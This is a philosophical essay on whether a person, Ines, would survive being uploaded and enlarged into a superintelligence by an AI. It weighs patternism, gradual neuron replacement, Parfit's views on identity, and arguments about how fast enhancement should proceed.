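If Ines became an upload to catch up with her AI, the AI would first copy or transfer her mind to a computer, then enlarge the upload until it was a superintelligence. She could survive the first change but not the second, though people often treat them as one. She might also survive having her mind enlarged inside her own body, but die if the AI copied it to a computer.

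The question is about numerical identity, which means being one and the same individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* entry distinguishes this from another sense of "the same person". If Ines lost much of her memory and became cold and suspicious, her friends might say that she was a different person now, but they would still be talking about one woman who had changed. The superintelligence may likewise be Ines, changed and grown, whether or not she is glad of it. If it isn't her, she is dead and someone else has the larger mind. Schneider points out that even keen supporters of enhancement should object to a procedure that kills Ines, because it doesn't enhance her.

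### What Ines might be

What changes a person can survive depends partly on what a person is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus or even dominant view on that question. Brenner (2024), in *Personal Ontology and Life after Death, Part 2*, likewise finds a range of candidates for what an uploaded person would be, including a soul, a computer, a pattern and nothing at all.

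Transhumanists usually accept patternism, the view that a person is a pattern of information processing and survives wherever that pattern continues. Kurzweil compares himself to the shape that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which lasts for years although the water changes every moment. Patternism is a modern form of the psychological theory of personal identity, which holds that people survive as long as their memories, character and ways of thinking continue.

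| Theory | What Ines is | Copying her mind to a computer | Enlarging her mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soul | A nonphysical mind | She survives only if her soul goes with the upload | She survives if the same soul stays |
| Organism | A living human animal | A scan that destroys her body kills her. She may survive if devices replace only her neurons and her body lives on | Harmless while her body lives |
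| Brain | A working brain, or whatever it gradually turns into | A destructive scan kills her. Gradual replacement may not | Harmless if the same hardware goes on supporting her mental life |
| Psychological continuity, or patternism | Her memories, character and ways of thinking | She survives if the upload is conscious, though a second copy causes trouble | She survives only if enough of her psychology carries on |
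| No self | Nothing beyond a stream of thoughts and experiences | Nobody exists to survive or die | The same, though a larger mind may still be worth creating |

The organism theory and patternism imply nearly opposite dangers. If Ines is an animal, copying is the danger, and her mind can grow to any size as long as her body stays alive. A patternist has little to fear from a perfect copy but has to say how much of the pattern can change while the person stays the same. The last row is also a simplification, because one school of Buddhists, the Personalists, held that persons are real, although neither identical to their bodies and mental processes nor different from them, as Coseru (2024) points out in *Artificial Minds and the Dilemma of Personal Identity*.

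Philosophers lean towards psychological theories of personal identity but disagree about whether a person would survive being duplicated. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey in which 43.7 percent of those who answered accepted or leaned towards a psychological view and 19.1 percent a biological one. Another 14.9 percent favoured a view on which identity is a further fact, beyond anything physical or psychological. The survey also asked about a machine that destroys a traveller and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere from new matter. The traveller survives according to 35.2 percent and dies according to 40.1 percent. Even among those with a psychological view, 22 percent said in a 2009 survey that the traveller dies.

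### A copy that leaves the original alive

An upload that felt nothing could hardly be Ines in any sense she cares about. Chalmers argues that a good enough upload would be conscious. He imagines replacing a brain bit by bit with computing elements that do exactly what the old bits did. If consciousness disappeared along the way, it would disappear either all at once, with the replacement of one tiny component, or gradually. In the gradual case, some people would see only in black and white, or see nothing, while behaving as they always had and insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both possibilities very hard to believe. Someone who thinks consciousness is essentially biological can still accept one of them and discount what those people say.

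Being conscious doesn't make an upload the same person either. If Ines had a twin who matched her molecule for molecule, the twin would have the same sorts of experience, but killing Ines would still end her life even if the twin survived. Wang (2026) turns this into a dilemma for all uploading, arguing that an unconscious upload isn't worth having and that a conscious upload's consciousness belongs to "it" and no longer to "me". The second claim needs an argument, and the usual one starts from a case in which the original survives the copying.

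In Chalmers's version, technicians upload a man called Dave and leave his brain and body intact. This results in two conscious beings, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. It seems natural for BioDave to keep Dave's friends and possessions, because BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a kind of copy. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it's hard to see how destroying BioDave would turn him into Dave.

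Schneider adapts a case of Parfit's to make the same point against patternism. In 2080 an astronaut agrees to travel by a new method. Scientists scan her brain, destroying it, and send the information to a distant planet, where a machine builds a new brain and body from it. If the scan had left her unharmed, the person on the planet clearly wouldn't have been her, since she would still be on Earth. Schneider holds that someone's identity can't depend on whether some other creature lives or dies. The person on the planet is therefore only a replica even when the original is gone. The replica has exactly the astronaut's pattern, so having the same pattern isn't enough to be the same person.

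A closest-continuer theorist can resist both arguments at the same step. On this theory, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her, so DigiDave is Dave only if BioDave is gone. Dave's survival then depends on what happens to somebody else, which Schneider rules out and Chalmers expects some people to find unacceptable. Saying that both beings are Dave would be worse, because they would then be identical to each other, even though they have different bodies and soon have different thoughts.

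Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is to treat the case as a fission, like one in which surgeons put the two halves of a brain into separate bodies and both halves keep working. On this view, Dave survives as each of the two resulting people without being numerically identical to either. The reply relies on Parfit's claim that identity is not what matters in survival, and it doesn't settle which of the two owns Dave's house. *The multiplicity objection against uploading optimism* (2025) also concludes that the possibility of several copies doesn't defeat the hope of a digital afterlife.

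Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, thinks an optimist needs a more drastic claim, namely that Ines is information, as a novel is. A fax machine sends instructions for printing another sheet and leaves the original where it was. Uploading also transmits information and leaves behind whatever stored it, so it could move Ines only if that claim is true. A novel survives the burning of its manuscript if there is another copy, but a painting is gone once its canvas burns, however good the photographs are. On most theories of identity, including the psychological ones, Ines is more like the painting. Those theories do allow her memories to move to a new body, but usually because a surgeon has moved the brain that holds them, whereas scanning transmits only the information.

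If Ines were like a novel, all her copies would be equally her, and the puzzle about BioDave would disappear. But it's hard to see how she could be, since a novel doesn't feel or do anything. According to The Philosophers' Magazine, Schneider's later book *Artificial You* (2019) raises a similar objection to the idea that the mind is software, which is that programs are abstract, whereas minds make things happen in the world.

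### Replacing the brain one percent at a time

Chalmers also gives an argument for optimism. Suppose that each month, surgeons replace one percent of Dave's brain with silicon circuits that do the same work, until none of the old brain is left after 100 months. It seems obvious that Dave survives the first month, and no later month looks any more dangerous. If he survives each month, he survives all 100, because if a is identical to b and b to c, then a is identical to c. A critic could object that one of the months kills him. But if the surgeons replaced one neuron at a time, the critic would have to say that replacing a single neuron can kill a man, even though people lose neurons all the time.

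Dave could also stay awake throughout. If replacing one neuron doesn't interrupt his stream of consciousness, a single stream runs from beginning to end, and Chalmers takes this as an extremely strong reason to think that one person has lived through it. He then imagines the process taking hours, then minutes, then seconds, and finally replacing the whole brain at once. If Dave survives the version that takes seconds, it is at least unclear why he would die in the instant one. Chalmers therefore has one argument that destructive uploading kills Dave and another that it doesn't. At least one must be unsound, but he doesn't claim to know which. He would hesitate before a destructive scan but happily accept gradual replacement.

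Schneider uses the same one-percent steps against patternism. After the first replacement, she argues, the patient is clearly still the original person. After the last, the patient is made entirely of new matter arranged in the old pattern, like the person on the distant planet, and so is a replica. At some percentage in between, replacing a few more cells would have to turn the person into a replica. She finds this absurd and concludes that something is deeply wrong with patternism.

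But a patternist doesn't have to accept that there is a critical percentage. The pattern is intact after every replacement, so according to patternism the patient survives all of them. The problem arises only for someone who agrees that the fully replaced patient is like the replica on the planet. That comparison is the weakest part of the argument, because the patient's brain kept working the whole time, whereas a machine assembled the replica's brain from a file.

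Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, deny that this difference matters. Replacing a brain's neurons at 1,000 a second would take about 1,000 days. They imagine ever faster rates, up to replacing every neuron at once, and argue that no slight increase in speed could make the procedure fatal. An instantly replaced brain would also be physically the same as one built from a scan, apart from its location. They conclude that Ines should trust both methods or neither, and they themselves trust both.

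Weber (2025), in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, argues that people already think how quickly an ordinary object's parts are replaced affects whether it remains the same object. A car that gets a new part now and then is still the same car, but it would be a different car if mechanics replaced every part in one day. Weber explains this by immanent causation, in which an object's own earlier state brings about its later state. New parts count as the object's own only after they have worked in it for a while.

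Suppose an object has 100 parts, and a new part becomes one of the old ones after three units of time. After ten units, 97 parts count as old if somebody replaces one part per unit, 85 if they replace five, and 70 if they replace ten. If they replace all 100 at once, no old parts remain to produce the next state, and the original object is gone. Silicon neurons would likewise become part of Ines's brain after working beside her biological ones. Gradual replacement would therefore turn one brain from biological into silicon, but a destructive scan would end one brain and start another. If a person lasts as long as her working brain does, Ines could survive the replacement but not the scan.

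Weber claims only that it's reasonable to prefer the gradual method, and the argument depends on the brain theory. Some psychological theorists accept any causal link between earlier and later mental states, and a scan provides one. The three units of time are made up for the example, and nobody knows how long a silicon neuron would have to work in Ines's head before it counted as hers.

Weber accepts that there may be no exact speed of replacement at which survival stops, just as no exact number of grains makes a heap. Ines would survive fully above some approximate level of immanent causation, and there would be borderline cases below it. The same answer works against Schneider's critical percentage, since there can be clear cases at both ends without a sharp line between them. People find this hard to accept about themselves. Weber thinks this is because they imagine their own survival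 from the inside, where a borderline case is impossible to picture, but that doesn't show that it couldn't happen.

Goldwater objects that gradual replacement isn't uploading at all, just as slowly replacing the fibres in a sheet of paper isn't faxing it. Weber considers this a dispute over a word, because gradual replacement promises many of the same benefits as uploading. But Ines wants to become a superintelligence, and a silicon brain that fits in her skull may be too small for that. In Chalmers's gradual method, the devices that replace her neurons could pass their work by radio to a computer elsewhere. Her mind would end up on that computer without anyone having sent a finished copy. Weber's argument might cover this too, because the old and new parts would work together throughout, but only if a brain spread over two places counts as a single object.

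### The general who forgot the orchard

Suppose Ines survives the copying and is now an upload with the mind of a fifty-year-old schoolteacher. Enlarging that mind raises a problem that the philosopher Thomas Reid illustrated in 1785. He described an officer who had been flogged as a boy for robbing an orchard. When the officer captured an enemy flag in his first campaign, he still remembered the flogging. Late in life, as a general, he remembered capturing the flag but had completely forgotten the flogging. If memory makes people who they are, the boy is the officer and the officer is the general, but the boy isn't the general, which is a contradiction.

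Reid concluded that the theory was wrong. He held that memory is evidence of identity but doesn't constitute it, and that identity has no degrees (Speaks 2006, *Thomas Reid on personal identity*). On his view, Ines could forget everything and still be Ines. Most psychological theorists prefer to repair the theory by distinguishing two relations. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links of memory, intention, belief and character between a person at two times, and the general has lost some of his links to the boy. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness, which the general has because the officer links him to the boy.

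The repair works for the general but may be too permissive for a superintelligence. If every version of Ines remembers the previous one well and shares most of its aims, the chain never breaks, even if the last version remembers nothing of her first fifty years and wants nothing that she wanted. Chalmers thinks it reasonable to say that a person survives even a complete change of cognitive architecture, if the change comes one component at a time and each stage has "reasonable psychological continuity" with the one before. This view leaves open how much continuity is reasonable.

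Schneider wants a principle that separates improving a person from replacing her. She thinks some cases are clear for a patternist. Tiny machines that repair ageing cells would leave the person as she was, while a procedure that erased her childhood memories would remove something essential. Other cases are unclear, such as a chess player deleting a few memories to get rid of bad habits, someone erasing an unhappy relationship, a law student adding a working-memory chip, or a person acquiring a bat's sense of echolocation. Schneider suggests that a patternist could count a change as safe if it mimics the way brains naturally change. That would count mild enhancements as safe, but becoming superintelligent isn't much like anything brains naturally do, and she suspects that it would mostly involve unclear cases.

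Some of her critics could fairly reply that nobody has such a principle for ordinary life either. Bostrom says that people shouldn't judge technological changes by a stricter standard than they apply to migration, a new career or a religious conversion. The comparison helps with the law student, but it helps less with a schoolteacher who becomes a superintelligence, because none of those ordinary changes has ever altered anyone that much.

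Coseru thinks part of the problem comes from assuming that identity and change are incompatible. If a living organism is a process, as some biologists now think, it consists of change, and growth needn't threaten its identity. But Coseru has in mind organisms that generate, organise and regulate themselves. An upload depends on power grids and factories, so it might not continue the process. Like the organism theory, this view suggests that a person could survive growth but might not survive copying.

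### Bostrom's seven conditions

Bostrom doesn't offer a sharp line, but he lists seven conditions under which he thinks the case for survival is strongest:

- The changes add new capacities or strengthen old ones, without sacrificing any.
- They happen gradually, over a long time.
- The person freely and competently chooses each step.
- Her new capacities don't stop her from using the old ones now and then.
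- She keeps her memories and many of her basic desires and dispositions.
- She keeps many of her relationships and social connections.
- The change fits her life story and her idea of herself.

He doesn't require all seven, and thinks that enough of a person's identity could survive if some of them failed.

Ines now lives as an upload in a simulated body, and her husband has stayed human. In the first ten years, she asks the AI for a reliable memory and enough working memory to hold a long proof in her head. She keeps teaching. She tells her friends that she always meant to learn some proper mathematics, and they remember her saying so. All seven conditions hold, unless we count forgetting as a capacity she has lost.

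A century later, she thinks thousands of times faster than her husband, mostly in ideas that no human language can express. To talk to him, she has to slow down or leave the conversation to a small part of her mind, and he can tell. Her relationships are probably the first thing she loses, because they depend on other people. The AI can store her memories and restore her abilities, but it can't keep her husband from feeling that her attention is mostly elsewhere. If he and her friends enlarged their minds at the same rate, those relationships could last much longer.

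Next, she would lose the use of her old abilities. She can't enjoy working out a detective story when she knows the murderer by the second page, and she can't puzzle over a pupil's mistake when she sees its cause at once. The AI could let her switch off the new faculties for an evening, which would satisfy Bostrom's wording, but she would be using her old abilities only by temporarily becoming roughly who she used to be. Choosing competently also becomes harder, because each enhancement leads to a mind she can't yet imagine.

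Ines's memories should last longest, because an upload can easily store fifty years of them. But they may eventually be fifty years out of many thousands, and the superintelligence may think of them as rarely as an old woman thinks of one afternoon at school. It would then have a record of Ines's life that had little effect on what it did. Her desires could disappear early or late, depending on how her values change as she grows. The condition about her life story is the easiest to meet, because almost any series of events fits some story and a superintelligence would be good at telling one.

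Not all of these failures threaten her existence. Widows and emigrants lose relationships without ceasing to exist, and on a psychological theory Ines could too. On such a theory, her survival depends mostly on whether her memories, desires and dispositions continue, and they would probably fade too slowly for anyone to name the day she ceased to exist. On the brain theory, she could fail most of the conditions and still exist, as long as the hardware that supported her mind had never stopped being hers.

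Uploads also raise a problem that growing children don't, because an upload can be backed up. Suppose the AI saved a copy of Ines on the day of her upload and runs it two centuries later. The copy thinks it was teaching yesterday, and it resembles the schoolteacher far more than the superintelligence does. If the closest continuer is the one whose mind is most similar to hers, the copy is now Ines, and the superintelligence stopped being Ines when the copy started running. It seems more sensible to say that the superintelligence is Ines, because it has lived through the years since the upload while the copy sat in storage. But that answer puts an unbroken history ahead of a matching pattern, and if a destructive scan produced the upload, a matching pattern may be all that connects it to the woman who was scanned.

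## Whether survival is worth having if identity is a matter of degree

On Parfit's view, nobody needs to settle whether the superintelligence or the revived backup is Ines. Once we know what each of them remembers, wants and intends, and how this came from her, we know everything that should matter to her. Asking which one is Ines may be like asking whether England was still the same nation after 1066. A historian can know everything that changed and still be unable to answer. People find this much harder to accept about themselves, because it seems that any future pain must either be theirs or not.

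### A double success

Parfit's *Personal Identity* (1971) supports this with an imaginary operation. Surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body. Both people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life. If only one half had survived, he would have survived too, since real patients have lived on with half their brain destroyed. Parfit argues that it would be strange if he died because the other half also survived.

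The man can't be just one of the two, because nothing favours either. He can't easily be both, because they are separate people who could live at opposite ends of the earth. So he is probably neither, yet Parfit thinks it would be absurd for him to dread the operation as death. That would be like thinking that a drug that doubled his years of life would kill him. The only difference is that the man's extra years run side by side. His relation to each of the two people contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, but that relation isn't identity, so identity isn't what matters.

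Psychological continuity and connectedness are what matter instead. Reid's general is still continuous with the boy in the orchard but has partly lost his connectedness to him. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) counts connectedness as strong if the number of direct links over each day is at least half the number in most actual lives. Continuity requires an unbroken chain of such days, so it can be all or nothing, while connectedness comes in degrees and usually fades with time.

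The theologian Joseph Butler objected that memory can't make someone the same person over time, because people can remember only their own experiences, so memory presupposes identity. Parfit answers by defining a quasi-memory as an apparent memory caused in the right way by an experience, whoever had it. In his example, Jane receives copies of some of Paul's memory traces. She seems to remember lightning striking a bell tower in Venice, where she has never been, and Paul confirms that he saw it. Jane has an accurate quasi-memory of Paul's experience without being Paul. A theory of survival can therefore appeal to quasi-memories without presupposing identity.

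Parfit imagines two people whose bodies grow together into one to show that survival can have degrees. The person who wakes up quasi-remembers both lives. If one liked Palladio and the other Giotto, the new person likes both, but if one loved red hair and the other hated it, the new person is indifferent to it. Parfit thinks the fusion is neither clearly survival nor clearly death, and remarks that only the very self-satisfied would regard losing a few of their traits as dying.

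Another of his examples is closer to Ines's second offer. He imagines beings with everlasting bodies whose memories, plans and traits last only for limited periods. Each is continuous with its whole past but connected only to the nearer parts. Parfit suggests that they say "I" only of the times to which they are closely connected, and speak of "an earlier self" or "a descendant self" for the rest. He says of some similar beings that the first in a long line is as distant from a remote descendant self as he is from his great-great-grandson. He thinks connectedness clearly matters more than continuity for these beings, though he admits he hasn't fully argued this for human beings.

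Parfit concludes in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* that if less of a person's present hopes, loves and ideals will survive into some distant part of her life, it can't be irrational for her to care less about that part. Ines could therefore reasonably care less about the superintelligence than about herself next year, even if both are her. But she needn't worry much about the scan that destroys her brain, because Parfit holds that these psychological relations matter whatever causes them. *On "The importance of self-identity"* (Parfit 1971) concludes that a kind of resurrection without the old body would be as good as survival.

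### Wanting it and thinking it possible

Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, argues that Parfit's conclusion undermines the usual case for becoming posthuman. People want to become posthuman so that they themselves can escape death and enjoy a far better life. According to Weir, this desire makes sense only if survival is a deep, all-or-nothing fact beyond the facts about someone's brain and psychology, which seems to require something like an indivisible soul.

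Transhumanists usually appeal to patternism to explain how a person could survive uploading. On this reductive view, survival consists of continuities that come in degrees, and people have to decide, partly arbitrarily, how much continuity is enough. If Parfit is right, survival in this sense doesn't matter in itself. Transhumanists therefore rely on one view of what a person is when they explain why they want to become posthuman and on an incompatible view when they explain how it is possible, which Weir calls "a kind of philosophical bait-and-switch".

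A transhumanist could keep the reductive view and deny that it makes survival less valuable. The philosopher Ernest Sosa imagines someone who loves cubes but has never cared whether things have six sides or square faces. When she learns that cubes just are six-sided solids with square faces, she should start valuing such solids rather than stop valuing cubes. Likewise, someone who learns that survival is psychological continuity without branching should value that continuity. Weir replies that someone who values amethyst because they believe it magically prevents drunkenness can reasonably value it less when they learn that it is ordinary violet quartz.

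Which comparison fits depends on why people care about surviving. Someone who loved amethyst for its colour would have no reason to change their mind. Ines wanted to wake up the next morning long before she had a theory of personal identity, and that desire may not have come from a hidden belief in souls. So Weir shows that people may revise their concern for survival, but not that they must. Sosa has more trouble with copies. If the AI made two uploads of Ines, he would have to say that she had not survived and treat this as a grave loss, even though either upload alone would have been as good as ordinary survival.

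Mark Johnston avoids this by saying that people can reasonably extend their self-concern to both copies. He thinks identity normally matters and treats branching as a bizarre exception. Weir replies that transhumanists are recommending exactly these bizarre cases. That is a good objection to a future full of copies, but a weaker one if the AI makes one upload of Ines and never runs a backup. Her growth would still be bizarre in another way, because no human life has ever changed so much. Even if she is willing to care about a second copy, she still wouldn't know how far to extend her concern along a single life that keeps changing.

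David Lewis tried to reconcile Parfit's view with common sense. He thought of a person as a series of brief person-stages joined by psychological continuity and connectedness. If someone will divide, there have been two people all along who share their early stages, and both survive. Parfit objected that one of the two might die soon after the division while the other lives for many years. Before the division, the one who dies early is connected to those later years, but they belong to the other person.

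Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replies that the shared stage does the thinking for both people, so it can't want one of them in particular to survive. It can want at least one of them to survive, or want both to. Lewis thinks the weaker wish is the one that matters, and tests this by imagining a kind of insurance. From time to time a machine records your mind, and after a fatal accident it plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a fresh body. If that would more or less satisfy you, your desire to survive is mainly the weaker one.

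Weir takes this as a concession that Lewis can't vindicate the ordinary wish to survive oneself. The concession matters little for Ines, because one wish could be satisfied without the other only if she divides. Weir's other objection is more serious for her. Lewis admits that the amount of connection needed to count as the same person is more or less arbitrary, and it would be odd for anything as important as her survival to depend on an arbitrary cutoff.

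A transhumanist could give up the reductive view, accept that identity is a deep further fact, and try to show that people would keep it. They might use Chalmers's argument about replacing the brain one percent at a time. Weir replies that he could survive having one percent of his brain replaced with a Lego brick, but not having all of it replaced with Lego. Silicon circuits, unlike Lego, would perform the functions of the old tissue, but anyone who says that this preserves the person is assuming what Chalmers set out to prove. If identity is independent of every physical and psychological fact, even Ines's superintelligent AI could know all those facts and still not know whether she had survived.

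The last option is to stop promising that people themselves will enjoy the posthuman world. Weir thinks few people would find this attractive. He would rather live on through his children and his philosophy articles than leave behind replicas that aren't him. He adds that anyone who values continuity for its own sake should prefer enhancements that change people as little as possible.

The dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who promises eternal life to readers who imagine they have souls. It helps Ines less with her choice, because the reductive view, if true, applies to her whichever offer she takes. On that view, even if she stays human, only the same sort of links will connect her to the woman who wakes up tomorrow, and these may also fade over several centuries of good health. She can still compare how much of her present self each offer would preserve.

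### Memories that nobody bothers to reconstruct

Agar thinks the links could lapse even if the larger mind lost no information. Danaher, who summarises the argument for IEET, says it relies on a common theory of memory, in which the brain keeps outlines of important events and fills them in later, using what the person now knows and cares about. In his last years Ronald Reagan reportedly forgot that he had been president. Agar speculates that Reagan still had many of the outlines but had lost the background knowledge he needed to fill them in.

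An enlarged mind might have the knowledge but no interest in using it. Danaher cycled 120 kilometres on the morning he wrote his summary and considered this an achievement, but a radically enhanced Danaher might think it too trivial to remember. Agar finds a fictional example in Banks's novel *Matter*. Anaplian comes from a society with roughly sixteenth-century technology, and after a series of radical enhancements she cares less and less about who she used to be. Danaher points out that she may have other reasons, since her people were backward and patriarchal.

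Reagan is a poor model for Ines, because he lost abilities and she would gain them. A larger mind could easily reconstruct an afternoon from her childhood. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that enhancement might strengthen the associations between memories over long periods, and that this is no more speculative than Agar's prediction. So the argument depends on what the larger mind would care about. People treasure memories for reasons other than the difficulty of what they did. A marathon runner can be fond of the memory of her first steps on a frozen pond, and parents keep their children's unskilled drawings. If the enlarged Ines still loves her husband, she will probably want to remember how they met, even if he now seems simple to her.

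Agar claims only that radical enhancement could break these links, and that people would be wise to avoid the risk. On Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher objects that the risk may be worth taking if the alternative is death. Agar agrees that it is sensible to jump from a car heading for a cliff, but would still rather survive as a moderately enhanced human. Ines can survive that way, because the first offer gives her health for as long as she likes. She therefore needs a better reason to take the risk than the fear of dying.

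### Bloggs, one day at a time

Bloggs's case shows what is at stake if Agar is right. He could have a better life by turning into Haydn, and Bostrom mentions that the change could be gradual. Suppose it takes thirty years, and that every morning Bloggs remembers the day before and still wants most of what he wanted then. Psychological continuity holds throughout, but by the end he has lost his memories, goals, skills and personality, and it is hard to see how Haydn's life has benefited him. For a better life to benefit the person who started out, it must therefore keep some direct connection to him, as well as psychological continuity.

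Bostrom's 170-year-old could plausibly keep what Bloggs loses. A superintelligence could keep it too, but if it never thought about Ines's life and no longer shared her aims, it would be to her roughly what Haydn is to Bloggs. In cases between these, she would have to weigh how good the later life is against how much of her is in it. Weir's advice to change as little as possible would follow only if continuity were all she valued. She might reasonably accept a weaker connection to a much better life, just as people leave home for a career that will change them. But Parfit doesn't say how much continuity a better life is worth, and it is doubtful that anyone could.

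### Wanting a successor

Some people would be content with a successor who wasn't them at all. Hughes (2013), in *Transhumanism and Personal Identity*, considers the self an illusion, and complains that most transhumanists still believe in it while planning to change every part of their minds. He describes an ethics that might follow, taken from Parfit, in which people would consider the interests of everyone in the future and give no special weight to their own. Someone might then do better to help all eighty-year-olds than to save for her own old age. Hughes notes that critics have scoffed at the idea that anyone could resemble strangers as closely as she resembles the future person in her own body. He also suggests that society might keep the fiction of personal identity because it is useful.

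Bostrom doesn't go as far. In a passage that Weir quotes, he says that people can value things other than themselves, and might be satisfied if some parts of them survived and flourished. Parents, for example, don't expect to be their children, or expect their children to remember their lives, yet many would give up a great deal for them. If Ines has spent thirty years trying to get children to love poetry, she might be glad if a far greater mind carried on that work, whether or not that mind was her.

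Agar accepts that some people may want posthuman children, but sees nothing wrong with preferring human ones, who are less likely to regard their parents as contemptibly primitive. The comparison with parenthood is also incomplete, because parents don't normally have to turn into their children, and most hope to be there while the children grow up.

If having a successor is good enough, it is unclear why the successor should come from Ines. The AI could design a new mind from nothing and make it just as able and happy. On Hughes's impartial ethics, this would be as good as enlarging her. On Parfit's view, she has some reason to prefer the upload, because its memories and intentions come from hers, while a mind that only resembled her would have no such link. But the AI could also give the new mind copies of her memories, as the surgeons did for Jane, and then it would be connected to her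 too. The more it received, the more it would resemble an upload. Her reason to prefer the upload is therefore only as strong as its connections to her, and if those fade completely, she has little reason to prefer it except its ancestry.

Ines already has a greater mind that cares about her projects, since the AI making the offers wants her life to go well and could take up her work with poetry if she asked. If all she wants is a successor of this kind, she doesn't need to become one. She could stay human, ask the AI to create another such mind, and get to know it.

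## Whether slow enhancement protects a person better than fast enhancement

For the larger mind to be more than Ines's successor, enough of her has to survive in it. People who favour enhancement usually recommend doing it slowly, and gradual change is one of Bostrom's seven conditions. Danaher asked Agar why someone couldn't become posthuman gradually, with each stage strongly linked to the one before.

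### Fifty small steps

Suppose the AI enlarges Ines's mind in steps, and each step keeps 95 percent of the direct psychological links that existed just before it. If the losses are random, each step also removes 5 percent of the remaining links to the schoolteacher, so the share left after *n* steps is 0.95ⁿ.

| Steps | Links left if each step keeps 95% | Links left if each step keeps 99% |
|---|---|---|
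| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 14 | 49% | 87% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |
| 250 | almost none | 8% |

Every version of Ines is closely linked to the next, so Parfit's chain of continuity never breaks. But after 14 steps she has lost more than half of her links to the schoolteacher she was at the start, and after 50 steps she has lost nearly all of them.

Fifty steps that each lose 5 percent leave 8 percent, whether they take an afternoon or five centuries. Smaller steps are easier to accept, but they don't preserve any more if she needs more of them to get equally far. For example, 250 steps that each lose 1 percent also leave 8 percent.

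She could do better by choosing what to keep. If the AI never changed a chosen fifth of her links, including her marriage and her love of poetry, about 26 percent of all her links would remain after 50 steps, and the share would never fall below 20 percent.

Philosophers disagree about whether 8 percent is too little. According to *Is Connectedness Necessary to What Matters in Survival?* (2001), the standard psychological theory allows a person to survive with no direct links, while Lewis held that survival requires them. He accepted that a human body that lived long enough would eventually belong to a different person. So fading links can end Ines's existence at any speed on Lewis's theory, but never on the standard one.

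Ines may even lose some links by waiting, because ordinary forgetting continues between the steps. Glannon had this kind of worry about 200-year lives. Bostrom replies that old people often remember their early adulthood well, that he can easily think of projects that would take him hundreds of years, and that better memory would solve the problem. But better memory is itself an enhancement, so if it would protect Ines, she has reason to get it early.

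### Dementia comes slowly too

In his answer to Danaher, Agar admits that an abrupt change is more frightening than a gradual one, but he says people can still have good reason to resist a gradual change. His example is dementia. Becoming demented overnight would be terrifying, but people should also try to prevent dementia that develops over years. A patient would take little comfort in hearing that each month she will be almost the same as she was the month before.

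This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that any outcome is acceptable if it is reached in small steps. It doesn't show that a larger mind is a bad outcome, because dementia destroys abilities and enhancement adds them. Agar needs his other arguments for that. Most people would also prefer slow dementia to sudden dementia, because it leaves them more good years first. Slow enhancement would likewise give Ines more decades as someone her friends recognise, but she could also have those decades by refusing enhancement.

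A sudden change isn't always harmful, either. Bostrom imagines a man on death row with one day to live who is pardoned and can now expect another 40 years, or 14,610 times as long. He might be stunned, but he doesn't cease to exist. However, the pardon changes his prospects without altering his mind, so the case shows only that people can survive a great shock.

Unlike Ines, a dementia patient also can't pause the change for ten years while she gets used to the latest stage, or have it undone.

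### What she could do between the steps

Waiting can help Ines if she uses the time to reduce what she loses in the next step. Suppose the AI gives her a much larger memory. She spends the following year rereading her diaries, teaching with her new abilities and going over old stories with her husband, so that the larger mind gets used to using what the smaller one knew. If each step then preserved 99 percent of her links instead of 95 percent, she would have 61 percent left after 50 steps instead of 8 percent. These figures are invented, but they show how time could matter even though the original calculation leaves it out.

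The AI might be able to do the same work in a second by connecting the old memories to the new abilities itself. But it would then be choosing which parts of her past should keep influencing her, and she may prefer to work that out by living with the new mind for a while.

She would also form new links, by making friends and starting projects that the next version of her will continue. These strengthen the connection between neighbouring versions but don't restore anything of the schoolteacher that she has lost. A very long life could therefore be closely connected from each version to the next and still have hardly any links back to its beginning.

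On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Bostrom suggested that people's present circumstances anchor them, and that they may in some sense lose themselves if they go too far beyond those circumstances. If Ines waited ten years between steps, she could finish teaching one group of pupils before she took up work that only her new mind could do. She would still have Year 9 classes to teach if she woke up with enormous abilities after making all the changes in one night.

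Slowness would also make mistakes easier to correct. In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky advises trying to change the environment before changing minds, and then preferring small mental changes to big ones. If the AI makes one change and waits, and Ines becomes impatient with her pupils, she has a good idea of the cause and can ask for the change to be undone. After ten simultaneous changes, she would find it much harder to tell which was responsible. Her husband can also help, because he knew her before and nobody has altered his judgement, although he'll be less help once he can no longer follow what she says.

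A chance to stop is worth little if Ines never seriously considers stopping. Each version of her will resemble the one that agreed to the last step, and will probably agree to the next for much the same reasons. She could ask the AI to stop after every fifth step, remind her of her original reasons for growing, and continue only if she requests it.

A person's friendships depend mainly on whether her friends are enhanced at the same rate as she is. Slow enhancement makes it easier for them to join her, especially if they need time to decide.

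### A good rate of growth

Yudkowsky thinks people should become more intelligent at a "eudaimonic" rate, meaning one at which they flourish. In *Free to Optimize* he writes that he doesn't want to stay the same person forever, but might want to change slowly. He gives no figure for the right rate, but explains how growth could be too slow or too fast.

Enhancement is too slow if a mind can no longer make use of what it learns. In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky points out that a first Rubik's Cube teaches someone general ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone. The second cube teaches them much less, and a larger cube adds only a little. He writes that "learning is fun, but it uses up fun". A growing mind can move on from problems that have become too easy to ones that used to be impossible. It also needs larger concepts to connect its experiences,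 or it will end up with a mass of unconnected memories.

Growth is too fast if people can't absorb their new intelligence before more arrives. They would also leave each level of mind after exploring only a tiny part of what it could enjoy. Yudkowsky expects some of this loss even at a good rate of growth, and compares himself to a player who wants to kill every monster in a computer game before moving to the next level. He asks how long someone would have to stay human to learn every distinct lesson in human history. Ines, at fifty, has barely started learning them, so on his account she could wait a very long time before growth became too slow.

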